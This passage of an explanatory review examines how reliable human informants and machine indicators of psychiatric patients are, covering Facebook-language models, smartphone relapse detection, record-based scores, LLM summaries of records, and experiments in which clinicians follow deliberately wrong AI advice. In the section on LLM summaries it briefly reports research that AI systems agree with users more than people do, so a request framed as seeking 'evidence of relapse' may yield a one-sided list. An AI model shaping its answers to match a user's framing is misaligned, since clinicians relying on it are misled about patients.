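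Other informants' reports are a partial check on a parent's ratings. If a parent's distress makes a child worse, the child and the other parent should notice some of the change. In *From Parent to Child to Parent*, a parent's symptoms correlated more strongly with that parent's ratings of the child than with the other parent's. *Neighbourhood and family correlates of immigrant children’s mental health*, a Canadian study, found that parents' distress and trauma were related to their reports of the child's problems but not to the child's own reports. Distress therefore probably affects how parents rate their children as well as how the children feel. It is still unclear whether distress makes the ratings less accurate, because a distressed parent might notice real symptoms that everyone else misses.

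Limited opportunity to observe has clearer effects. When Nielsen and colleagues scored symptoms from the informant's questionnaire alone, delusions averaged 2.3, compared with 3.3 from the patient interview, and hallucinations averaged 2.6, compared with 3.5. Excitement, which is easy to see from outside, scored higher from the informant's questionnaire, at 2.2 compared with 1.5. Adults also have less opportunity to observe children as they grow up. Between the ages of 9 and 14, young people's ratings of their own symptoms rose, while caregivers' ratings stayed almost flat and teachers' fell. Even a parent may know little about an adult child. In *Associations of Anxiety and Depression and Hypomanic Traits with Self-Informant Discrepancies*, a study of 217 adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), 32 of the parents fell into the "less familiar" category.

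Informants may also have motives to minimise or exaggerate. A patient might hide symptoms because she fears admission, or her sister might exaggerate them because she is exhausted from looking after her. Booth and colleagues note that in clinics parents tend to report more symptoms than their children do, the reverse of the pattern in the general population. Parents who want treatment for a child might well emphasise the problems, but selection could produce the same reversal without any exaggeration, because parents usually arrange the care and the children of unworried parents seldom reach a clinic.

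Motives also seem likely to affect reports when there is family conflict. Young people who described more conflict at home reported more symptoms than their caregivers did. The caregivers may have been playing the symptoms down, but the gap between young people and teachers also widened, and teachers have no obvious stake in the conflict. Ratings alone rarely reveal a motive. *Dimensional models of personality disorders* advises considering the informant's motives, their relationship to the patient and how rare the behaviour is.

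### What disagreement means

Some researchers treat disagreement between informants mainly as error. *Incremental Validity and Informant Effect from a Multi-Method Perspective* describes informant effects as bias and regards the combined judgment of several knowledgeable informants as the most reliable source. Averaging their reports works well when their errors are independent, because one person's overstatement offsets another's understatement. But averaging would make a severe problem that appears only at school look like a mild problem everywhere.

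De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, argue that disagreement between informants often carries information about context. They compare informants to a journalist's sources, whom the journalist chooses because they saw different parts of the story. They call for a moratorium on applying measurement invariance techniques to informants' reports. These techniques are statistical methods that test whether a questionnaire works in the same way under different conditions. They suit an exam, where a question that is harder for one group than for an equally able group is flawed. De Los Reyes and colleagues argue that using them on informants' reports would treat the difference between home and school as a flaw.

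Booth and colleagues found that parents and adolescents responded differently to the item about worrying, which asks parents about "many worries" and adolescents whether they "worry a lot". If two people understand a question differently, the gap between their answers is partly due to wording. An analyst who doesn't check for this could mistake the effect of wording for a difference between home and school.

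If the context argument is right, people who see a child in the same setting should agree more, and the correlations of 0.60 and 0.28 fit this. But two parents also discuss the child and share ideas of what is normal, so some of the extra agreement may be shared bias. *Whose School Is Safe?* sets out a stricter prediction, that each informant should be most accurate about outcomes in the setting they observe. The depression findings fit this only loosely. Adolescents did better on current episodes, which they experience directly, but setting does not explain why caregivers did better on future ones.

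If disagreement between informants is informative, it should help to predict outcomes. Martinez and colleagues cite a study by Makol and colleagues of adolescents in inpatient psychiatric care. Those whose caregivers reported more internalising symptoms than they did themselves were more likely to be suicidal on admission and to receive intensive treatment. The suicidality result is stronger evidence, because a worried caregiver can press for more treatment. In the memory clinic study, however, the gap between the two ratings explained an average of only 2% of the variation in cognitive performance, compared with 6% for the two ratings entered separately. Whenever the gap seemed to predict performance, only the relative's rating did so in the separate analysis. A clinician there would have learned more from the relative's rating than from how far it differed from the patient's.

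Statistical models that divide ratings into components do not settle the dispute. *Mental health among children and adolescents*, a study of 1,284 Chilean adolescents, separated the variation in each score into a trait component (shared by the adolescent's and the parent's reports), a component specific to the informant, and an unexplained remainder. For adolescents' reports of their own emotional symptoms, the shares were 10%, 41% and 49%. The small trait share does not necessarily mean that adolescents are poor judges of their own feelings, because the informant's share includes private knowledge as well as bias. An adolescent who is sad and has told nobody would also lower the trait share, since her parent's report could not match hers.

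Bias explains part of informants' ratings, but not all. *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* points out that if ratings were nothing but bias, different people's ratings would hardly correlate. But the link between a parent's distress and that parent's ratings is hard to put down entirely to context. Many disagreements between informants could come from either bias or context. Martinez and colleagues found that teachers' symptom ratings, relative to caregivers', were higher for non-white pupils than for white pupils. The teachers may have been prejudiced, or the pupils may have behaved differently under school rules that did not suit them. A study would need independent observers in the classroom to tell these apart.

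### The clinician as a judge of testimony

A clinician has to decide how much weight to give each informant's account. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* notes that there are no consensus guidelines for combining these reports. According to *Dimensional models of personality disorders*, clinicians also tend to look for evidence that supports their first hypothesis and to discount other evidence. A psychiatrist who already suspects a relapse may hear a sister's worry as confirmation and the patient's denial as lack of insight. Nothing the patient says can then count as evidence that the patient is well, and the psychiatrist may disbelieve the patient unfairly.

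Even trained raters with written rules use their own judgment. Under the PANSS instructions, raters should score two symptoms, passive social withdrawal and active social avoidance, from the informant's account alone. Nielsen and colleagues' raters evidently used the interview as well, because their average scores were 2.9 and 2.2, while the informants' questionnaires alone gave 2.5 and 1.8. Nielsen and colleagues think the interview was relevant and suggest changing the rule. The raters may have been right to depart from it, but two teams that handled the rule differently would give the same patient different scores.

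Diagnoses have the same weakness. Giannakopoulos and Prassou found that agreement between informants about which adolescents had ADHD was generally poor and depended on how a study defined impairment and combined the reports. Developers who train or test a machine indicator against a clinical diagnosis therefore rely on someone's decision about which informants to believe.

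## How reliable machine indicators of patients are

Researchers test a machine indicator's accuracy by comparing it with a reference standard, usually a recorded diagnosis, a questionnaire or a clinical interview. All of these rest on human reports and judgments, so an indicator that closely matches its reference may reproduce human mistakes, and one that disagrees may occasionally be right.

Many studies report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and researchers usually treat 0.7 as the threshold for good discrimination. The AUC does not reflect how common the condition is, so clinicians cannot infer from it how often a flag will be right.

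### Social media posts

For *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues asked patients at a large American emergency department to share their Facebook posts and medical records. Of the 683 patients in the analysis, 114 had a recorded diagnosis of depression. The researchers compared what those 114 had posted before the diagnosis first appeared with posts from the same period by the other 569. A model based on the wording of the posts reached an AUC of 0.69, while demographic characteristics alone reached 0.57. Among 307 patients who had posted regularly enough, posts from the six months before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72, but posts that ended three months before it gave 0.62.

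Suppose a clinic used a model with an AUC of 0.69 on 600 patients, 100 of them depressed, which is about the proportion in the study. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of the patients without depression would correctly flag about 44% of those with it. The clinic would get 144 flags, 44 of them correct, and miss 56 depressed patients. The model would classify 74% of the 600 patients correctly, fewer than the 83% it would get right by calling nobody depressed. Eichstaedt similarly notes in Newswise's *Linguistic red flags from Facebook posts can predict future depression diagnoses* that an algorithm that found no depression at all would be 85% accurate if 15% of patients had it.

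Eichstaedt and colleagues conclude that their Facebook model performs about as well as screening questionnaires. But the questionnaire results came from a different study, of 1,551 elderly adults, so the two methods were tested on different patients. That study treated the questionnaires as the reference and tested diagnoses in insurance claims against them. Eichstaedt and colleagues reworked its figures to make the diagnoses the reference. If a questionnaire or the model detected depression that no doctor had recorded, the result would therefore count as a false alarm.

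Using recorded diagnoses may also have taught the model to detect something other than depression. Patients who later received a diagnosis wrote more about hospitals, pain and surgery, and this topic was more strongly associated with the diagnosis than topics about crying or loneliness. Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that depressed people visit emergency departments more often, but anyone who sees doctors often has more chances to be diagnosed. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, a study of 999 patients, found that Facebook language predicted 18 of 21 categories of disease better than demographics did, and worked particularly well for diabetes, depression and psychosis. Wording that helps to predict diabetes probably reflects a person's circumstances as much as their state of mind.

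Machine indicators sometimes add little to what a clinician already knows. In *Head versus heart*, predictions from Facebook language correlated at 0.31 with depression scores, but predictions from age and gender alone correlated at 0.25, and combining the two raised the correlation to only 0.32. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites a higher correlation of 0.39 for Facebook posts in an earlier study. The Facebook correlations are close to or slightly above the average of 0.28 between different informants' reports on the same child, but a relative's report does not get its accuracy from the patient's age, as a prediction from language partly can.

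*Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* (Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues, 2020) used clinically confirmed diagnoses instead of codes in a record. Seventy-nine people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders, 74 with mood disorders and 70 healthy volunteers supplied 3.4 million Facebook messages and 142,390 images. The patients' data came from the 18 months before their first psychiatric hospitalisation. The software separated patients from healthy volunteers with an AUC of 0.76 for schizophrenia spectrum disorders and 0.77 for mood disorders, and separated the two patient groups with an AUC of 0.72. When it had to choose among all three groups, it classified between 52% and 57% of each group correctly, compared with 29% to 37% by chance.

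These results come from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train a model on part of a sample and test it on the rest. The researchers did not test the software on people recruited by anyone else. The groups also differed in ways unrelated to illness. Men made up 67% of the schizophrenia group but 29% of the volunteers, although Birnbaum and colleagues found no link between sex, age or race and language within either group. Patients posted smaller photographs than volunteers did, and the researchers could not rule out that different phones explained the difference.

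The software's performance hardly improved as hospitalisation approached. For mood disorders, the AUC was 0.71 in the last three months and 0.68 more than a year earlier. Splitting the data into shorter periods left less text for each, which may have hidden an improvement. But a model that works about as well so far in advance may be detecting a lasting trait, and a psychiatrist watching for a relapse could not use it to decide when to act.

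In some of its apparent errors, the software may have detected real symptoms that a single diagnostic label leaves out. It repeatedly put 22 participants in the wrong group, and for 11 of these it confused schizophrenia spectrum disorders with mood disorders. Eight of the 11 had a schizophrenia spectrum diagnosis but the software classified them as having mood disorders, and the medical records of seven of those eight described significant mood symptoms.

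A much smaller study tested whether posts contain information about symptom severity. In *Blinded Clinical Ratings of Social Media Data* (2020), psychiatrists, other clinicians and two staff members rated symptoms from the de-identified Facebook posts of 8 people with schizophrenia, 7 with depression and 8 healthy volunteers. Their ratings correlated significantly with ratings from in-person assessments, but only trends towards significance remained when the analysis accounted for several raters having judged the same 23 people. Because the raters were human, the study supports the use of posts as raw material but doesn't show that software can interpret them. The correlation also doesn't show that raters could follow one patient from month to month, since a rater who could only tell ill people from healthy ones would still produce a correlation.

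The patients who post least on social media may be the ones who most need a clinic's attention. Kelly, Spaderna and colleagues (2021), who ran the blinded study, note in *Can language use in social media help* that elderly, homeless and imprisoned people, people who cannot read, and minority groups may have less opportunity to provide social media data.

### Social media models in new groups

Few researchers can recruit hundreds of people with confirmed diagnoses, so many have trained models on substitutes for a diagnosis. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested three such substitutes for schizophrenia. They trained one model on followers of a schizophrenia support organisation's Twitter account, another on people who had tweeted that they had the diagnosis, and a third on people whose tweeted diagnosis psychiatrists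 had judged genuine. They trained a fourth on patients with a clinical diagnosis, then tested all four on 20 other diagnosed patients and 9 healthy volunteers.

| What the model treated as schizophrenia | People with this label in training | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on diagnosed patients and volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a support organisation | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Tweeting about having the diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
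| A tweeted diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| A clinical diagnosis | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model that scored best on its own data did worse than guessing when tested on real patients and healthy volunteers. It labelled 5 of the 9 volunteers as having schizophrenia, but only 2 of the 20 patients. Followers of a support organisation include carers, clinicians and campaigners, so the model had learned to recognise people who talk about mental health. It also treated swearing as a sign of good health, but Birnbaum and colleagues' patients swore more than their volunteers.

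The comparison favours the fourth model in some ways. The first three were trained on Twitter data, but 99% of the patients' and volunteers' posts came from Facebook, so the change of platform may explain part of the failure. The test group also had only 20 patients and 9 volunteers, so the AUC of 0.82 has a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.97. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.95 to 0.20.

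Methods have been slow to improve. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, a critical review of 75 studies, found no standardised process for judging the validity of such research. *Contextual Gaps in Machine Learning for Mental Illness Prediction* reported in October 2023 that teams were still using substitute labels to save labour, although nobody had determined whether they were valid.

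A model trained on a sound label can still work poorly for some groups. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) reports on 868 Americans, half Black and half White and matched for age and gender, who completed a depression questionnaire and shared their Facebook posts. A model trained on White participants' posts made predictions that correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.39 for other White participants but only 0.13 for Black participants. The predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores in the first group and less than 2% in the second.

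Even when Rai and colleagues trained a model on a similar amount of text from Black people's posts, its predictions still had a correlation of only 0.13 with depression severity among Black participants, compared with 0.20 among White participants. Part of the reason may be that White participants with more severe depression used words such as "I" and "me" more often, while Black participants' use of these words did not vary with depression.

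De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that the result may have more to do with Facebook than with language, because Black users may have particular reasons to keep mental illness out of public posts. Newer language models, trained on far more varied text, might also find patterns that older ones missed. This second suggestion needs testing, since Rai and colleagues found the same gap with simple word counts as with an older language model. Rai told Penn Today that researchers may need more data to learn the patterns in Black people's posts. Whichever explanation is right, one of these models would tell a clinician very little about depression in a Black patient.

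More recent research has not settled the question. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, a study of young adults, found markers of depression in accounts of bad memories but not good ones, and lists race and older age as limits on how far its findings apply. If the same holds for posts, a depressed patient who shares only holiday photographs and good news will give the software little to detect. In *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, people answer direct questions in their own words and software analyses the answers. The paper reports that earlier studies of this approach showed high validity. But patients can hide a relapse when answering questions, a problem that unprompted data were supposed to avoid.

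### Phones and wearables

A phone can collect data without its owner reporting anything. Henson and colleagues followed 63 people with schizophrenia and 27 controls for three to six months. Their software estimated each person's usual pattern and marked the days that departed from it, rather than comparing people with an average patient. Sensitivity for relapse was 89%, but only about three in ten of the patients relapsed, so that figure is based on roughly 19 people. Two more missed relapses would have lowered it to about 79%.

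Henson and colleagues warn that software may classify a phone left on a table for several hours as inactivity or sleep. This mistake can cause a false alarm or prevent a true one. The software may record a day of withdrawal if the psychiatrist's patient goes out without her phone, or a good night's sleep if she paces the flat all night while the phone lies on the kitchen table.

Slack and Barclay (2023), in *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, point out that Henson and colleagues found more anomalies in movement and calls than in patients' survey answers. The phone may have detected changes that patients did not notice or report, or the sensor data may have been noisier. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by counting anomalies, so they have to check whether the extra ones precede relapses.

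*Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19* (2023) then tested the same method prospectively at three sites in the United States and India. According to the review *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, 20 of the 76 patients relapsed, anomalies were 2.12 times as frequent in the month before a relapse, and the method had a sensitivity of 0.6% and a specificity of 99.7%. These figures look strange next to those of Henson and colleagues, probably because they count days instead of patients. The software marked a day only if data that unusual would arise less than 0.5% of the time under the patient's normal pattern, so it left almost every day unmarked, whether or not a relapse was coming.

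The review takes the high specificity as evidence that changes in behaviour characterise relapses. But such a strict threshold would produce high specificity even if behaviour had nothing to do with relapse. The doubled rate of anomalies is better evidence, though it does not make a single anomaly very informative. Up to 20% of people with schizophrenia relapse in a year. If one patient in five relapses once in that time, the months before relapses make up about 1.6% of monitored days. Even if anomalies are twice as frequent in those months, only about 3% of all anomalies would occur then.

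Reviewers have drawn very different conclusions about this field. The systematic review *Digital Phenotyping for Monitoring Mental Disorders* describes relapse prediction in schizophrenia as very effective. A more cautious review, *Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis*, cites research in which anomalies appeared 9 to 14 days before a relapse. It also cites a study in which the median frequency of anomalies rose by 108% in the 30 days before a relapse. It concludes that randomised trials are still needed to establish whether acting on the anomalies helps patients.

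Studies of phone-sensor data often have small samples. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies that used only phone sensors and found a median sample of 52 people. The studies often described their sensors incompletely and seldom reported how much data was missing. Missing data could matter a great deal in studies of relapse, because a patient who is becoming unwell may stop charging or carrying the phone. Researchers who exclude days without data may therefore lose the most informative days.

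Dumas and colleagues also found that 41 of the studies used clinical scales, mostly questionnaires, as their reference, while only 9 used diagnoses that a clinician had confirmed. This weakens a common argument for digital phenotyping, which Slack and Barclay quote from several publications, that phone data are more objective than patients' reports. A phone's record of its own movement is objective in that sense, but an estimate of mood is inferred from that record. A test against a questionnaire counts every disagreement as the phone's error, so it cannot show that the phone is more accurate than the patient.

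Evidence from wearables often addresses the clinical question even less directly. Slack and Barclay describe a study in which 30 people with schizophrenia moved less and had less variable heart rates than 25 healthy controls, and the researchers suggested that such measurements might help prevent relapse. But the differences may come from medication or years of illness, and they do not show that the measurements change before a relapse.

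The same behaviour can also mean different things for different people. A week at home may be a warning sign for a travelling salesman but normal for someone who works from home. In *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) found that the phone-recorded behaviours that predicted depression varied between demographic and socioeconomic groups. Their tool wrongly rated some groups with depression as at lower risk than healthier groups. *Illuminating the Unseen* (2024), which examines the fairness of eight algorithms for detecting depression from phones and Fitbits, adds that developers need to consider when people's data were collected and on what kind of device. Comparing patients with their own past, as Henson and colleagues did, removes some of these differences, but it does not help when a patient's circumstances change, for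 example when she sprains an ankle or loses her job.

### Scores based on medical records

A model trained on medical records learns what health services did, which may differ from what patients needed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the health systems treated this prediction as a measure of need. But less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

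The software predicted costs well, so a validation study that looked only at costs would have missed its bias. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the bias by comparing the scores with other measures of health, such as how many chronic conditions patients had. The same problem can arise in psychiatry when a hospital trains a model to predict admission, because admission may depend on things other than how ill a patient is, such as whether a relative calls the ward every day.

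Copied notes give some statements more weight than they deserve. Imagine a junior doctor writes "?bipolar" after a difficult night in the emergency department. The next doctor copies the old history into a new note and drops the question mark, and two later clinics copy that note. The record now contains four mentions of bipolar disorder, all from one doctor's guess. Software that counts mentions, or treats each note as a separate observation, will take them as strong evidence. A careful reader of the notes might notice the identical wording and look for the first note, but someone who sees only a dashboard score has no reason to look.

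Stigmatising language in clinical notes can influence a model's predictions. One clinician might write that a patient "refuses medication", and another that the same patient stopped because the tablets made her too sleepy to work. If a model has learned that patients described as refusing treatment miss more appointments, it may give her a higher risk score from the first note than from the second. The prediction may even be correct, since a patient who feels that staff dislike her has a reason to stay away. If clinicians use such language more often about one ethnic group, the model's scores can reflect that difference even when it has no information about ethnicity.

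More representative data would not solve all of this. *When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026) distinguishes who appears in a training set from whether what they said was reliable. Clinicians learn to check a patient's account against observation and collateral information, but training data may contain the account without the check. The article is about the text and human ratings that developers use to train language models. It offers its argument as a clinical hypothesis and does not measure how much unreliable self-report any training set contains. The problem may be smaller in medical records, because a clinician has usually heard and judged the patient's account. But if the clinician wrongly believed or disbelieved the patient, a model trained on the record will learn from that mistake.

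### LLM summaries of records

A summary can be wrong even if every sentence in it comes from the record. If the record lists "bipolar disorder" because of copied notes, a summary that accurately reflects the record will include the diagnosis too, and will probably omit the notes that might have raised doubts. Researchers who evaluate summaries therefore need to check both whether a summary matches the record, which takes careful reading, and whether the record is right about the patient, which may require an interview.

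In the reviews of AI scribes that van Zyl describes, no system was consistently free of error, but these reviews concern notes drafted from consultations. Software that summarises years of records has to choose among hundreds of entries, so omissions are easier to make and also harder to detect. A reader can check a doubtful sentence by searching the record for it, but the summary is meant to save them from reading the whole record, which is the only way to find what was left out.

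An error rate for summaries means little unless the reader knows whether it counts sentences or whole summaries. Suppose 1% of the sentences an LLM writes are false, and errors occur independently. About 26% of its 30-sentence summaries would then contain at least one false sentence, so one evaluator could report an error rate of 1% and another a rate of 26% for the same software. Neither figure would include omissions or distinguish a wrong date from a wrong diagnosis. The rate also applies only to the model, instructions and type of record tested, so a hospital that changes any of these needs to measure it again.

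How a clinician asks for a summary may affect what it contains. Tahseen cites research in which AI systems agreed with users more often than other people did, and people sometimes rated agreeable answers above truthful ones. A psychiatrist who asks an LLM for "evidence of relapse" in a record may get a list of worrying entries, while asking for evidence of recovery might produce an equally fluent list of reassuring ones.

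### Informants and indicators compared

Most scoring software gives the same result whenever it receives the same data, whereas a tired relative may describe the same patient inconsistently. The software's consistency is of limited use, because a new phone, a flat battery or a copied note can change the data even when the patient's condition has not changed. An LLM may also word its summary of the same record differently each time.

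A clinician can't question a machine indicator as they could a patient's sister, but they can ask the patient about the data. The patient may explain, for example, that she left her phone at home or that a post quoted a song. This check works only if the clinician is prepared to believe the answer, and Slack and Barclay warn that it may fail in psychiatry, because clinicians sometimes treat a patient's disagreement as a symptom of the illness.

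| | Human informants | Social media indicators | Phone and wearable indicators | Record-based scores and LLM summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they observe | Patients report their own feelings; others report what they see and hear | What a person writes or shares, often for an audience | Movement, calls, screen use and bodily signals | What clinicians recorded, ordered and decided |
| Stability | Informants agree with their own earlier ratings more than with each other; a stable rating may be a stable bias | Performance changed little over 18 months in one study, possibly because the model detected a lasting trait | Varies with the device, missing data and changes in routine | Scores are repeatable for the same record; LLM wording may vary |
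| Accuracy | Depends on the outcome and on what the informant could observe | AUC of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a study; can fall to chance or below in new groups | Promising in small studies; anomalies roughly double before a relapse, but most are unrelated to one | Depends on the label and the record; a faithful summary can repeat a false entry |
| Typical bias | Poor recall, wish to make a good impression, own distress, limited contact | Training labels that do not match diagnoses; weaker results for Black users; silence from people who do not post | Treats the phone's behaviour as the patient's; the same behaviour has different meanings in different groups | Past differences in care, copied guesses, stigmatising wording, omissions |
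| Who can distort them | The patient or relative, through fear, exhaustion or a wish for treatment | The user, who may write differently if a clinician is watching | The owner or anyone who borrows the phone, often by accident | Earlier clinicians, coders and anyone who copies a note; for LLMs, also the person who writes the request |
| Whether a clinician can question them | Yes, including about what they saw and when | Not directly; the patient can explain a post | Not directly; the patient can explain a change in routine | Not directly; a clinician can trace an entry or ask its author, if the system shows the source |

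## Experiments that give clinicians wrong machine advice

A wrong indicator does less harm if the clinician notices the error. To measure how often clinicians notice, researchers choose cases for which experts have settled the correct answer, prepare advice for each case, deliberately make some of it wrong, and count how many clinicians follow the wrong advice. Waiting for a tool to fail on its own would be difficult, because a good tool fails rarely and nobody may realise at the time that it has.

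Some clinicians would have given the same wrong answer without advice, so the number of wrong answers should be compared with that of clinicians who had no advice, or with each clinician's own first answer. Some of the best-known experiments instead compare answers given after wrong advice with answers given after correct advice. The difference is harder to interpret because it combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice.

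### Early experiments

In 2017 Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list of medicines contained one serious mistake. The system gave correct alerts for three patients and no alerts for another three. For the last three, it flagged a safe medicine instead of the mistake. The students missed 49% of the mistakes without alerts, 8% with correct alerts and 78% with wrong ones. They also withheld 64% of the safe medicines that the system wrongly flagged, compared with 7% of similar medicines when there were no alerts. They could open a drug reference at any time, and the researchers had told them to trust it over the alerts.

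Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the system was simulated and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The 60-point gap among the least experienced does not measure the harm from wrong advice, because both figures come from readings with advice. Without advice, they would probably have scored somewhere in between.

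In the same year, Jabbour and colleagues tested systematically biased models, which make the same kind of mistake about the same kind of patient. These models made clinicians less accurate, and showing clinicians which part of an image the model used did not reliably prevent this. Both the repetition and the explanations should have made the mistakes easier to spot.

### A trial with AI-trained physicians

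Teaching doctors how LLMs fail is an obvious defence against automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), conventional resources, or both.

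The researchers randomly chose 22 of the physicians to receive recommendations with errors inserted for three of the six vignettes. The other 22 received error-free recommendations. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for errors that a trained doctor could identify. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

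Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half the vignettes contained none. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered vignettes, and all six were about equally hard, the physicians with planted errors put the correct diagnosis first in only about 62% of the altered cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of these physicians never saw the errors. If the errors had no effect on those who didn't consult it, those who did were right in only about half of the altered cases. These rough estimates suggest that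 the errors had a large effect on the physicians who read them.

It is much less clear that the errors left physicians worse off than they would have been without an LLM. The published conclusion is that wrong recommendations degrade performance by inducing automation bias, but everyone in the trial had access to the recommendations. Only a drop below the physicians' unaided score can be evidence of over-trust. That drop would be about 10 points if they would have scored 83% unaided, but less than 2 if they would have scored 75%. The rest of the roughly 12-point gap between them and the physicians given error-free recommendations would reflect good advice they did not receive.

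*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) did include physicians without an LLM. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources alone, a difference that was not significant. If an LLM adds so little, most of the gap in the Pakistani trial is harm from the wrong advice. But GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same task, so physicians who know how to use an LLM might gain far more than 2 points, and those in the Pakistani trial had just spent 20 hours learning how.

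The trial also cannot show whether the training helped, because all the physicians received it. Twenty hours of training did not make them immune to errors, but untrained physicians might have done worse. Because the trial compared groups, it does not show how many physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis and how many had not yet formed one when they opened ChatGPT. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

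### Wrong advice compared with no advice

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* describes an experiment in which clinicians selected antidepressants with a correct recommendation, an incorrect one or none. Including a condition with no recommendation means the experiment can separate the harm of incorrect advice from the lost benefit of correct advice. Accuracy, judged against experts' choices, was 0.384 with correct recommendations, 0.357 with none and 0.299 with incorrect ones.

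The difference between correct and incorrect advice is therefore 0.085. About two thirds of this (0.058) is harm from incorrect advice, and the rest (0.027) is the lost benefit of correct advice. That benefit was not statistically significant. A trial that compared only correct with incorrect advice would have overstated the harm by nearly half.

Wrong advice did not significantly lower the clinicians' confidence, which averaged 3.67 with no recommendation and 3.62 with an incorrect one. They rated incorrect recommendations only slightly less useful than correct ones (3.40 against 3.52), so they seem to have had some sense that something was wrong, but not enough to keep the advice from making their choices worse.

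In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, saw fictitious AI advice and answered again. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and the share of correct management plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. Correct advice on everyday cases raised the share of correct diagnoses from 73.6% to 86.8%. A doctor who is wrong and more confident has less reason to ask a colleague or see the patient again, so the error may last longer.

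### Answers before and after the advice

Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, studied decisions similar to those of the psychiatrist with the amber flag. They asked 420 American primary care physicians about a fictional patient with symptoms of depression or ADHD. The physicians first judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or a referral. They then read about an AI tool, saw a recommendation that the researchers had assigned at random, and made a final decision.

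| Physician's first judgement | Changed after the AI recommended treatment | Changed after the AI recommended no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Not a good candidate | 66.7% | 18.2% |
| Good candidate | 4.6% | 21.6% |

Some physicians changed their decision even when the AI agreed with them, which gives a rough measure of ordinary inconsistency. Disagreement from the AI raised the share who changed by about 48 percentage points among physicians who initially opposed treatment (66.7% minus 18.2%), but by only 17 points among those who initially favoured it. For physicians who initially opposed treatment, the odds of changing were 9 times as high when the AI disagreed, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 28.9).

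Recommendations to act therefore seem to have been more persuasive than recommendations to hold back. Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians may fear liability if they refuse an action the software explicitly recommended. The next steps were also fairly low-risk, so undecided physicians may have seen little harm in taking them. If the same is true of relapse alarms, a false alarm will influence a psychiatrist more than false reassurance will.

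Many physicians did not recognise or did not admit the AI's influence. Among those who had opposed treatment and then saw a recommendation to treat, 67% changed their decision, or 48 percentage points after allowing for inconsistency, but only 27% said they would have decided differently without the AI. The vignettes had no correct answer, so Ryan and colleagues could measure how much the advice changed physicians' decisions but not whether those decisions should have changed.

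The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues did have correct answers, and it used a working AI instead of planted errors. The AI detected cells very accurately in about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors in the rest. Laboratories need about 25% tumour cells in a sample for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the correct answer.

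In 67 of 560 assessments with AI, a pathologist moved their estimate across that line to agree with the software. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 created one. The 38 new mistakes, out of 560 assessments, give the 7% rate of automation bias. Yet the estimates became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7.

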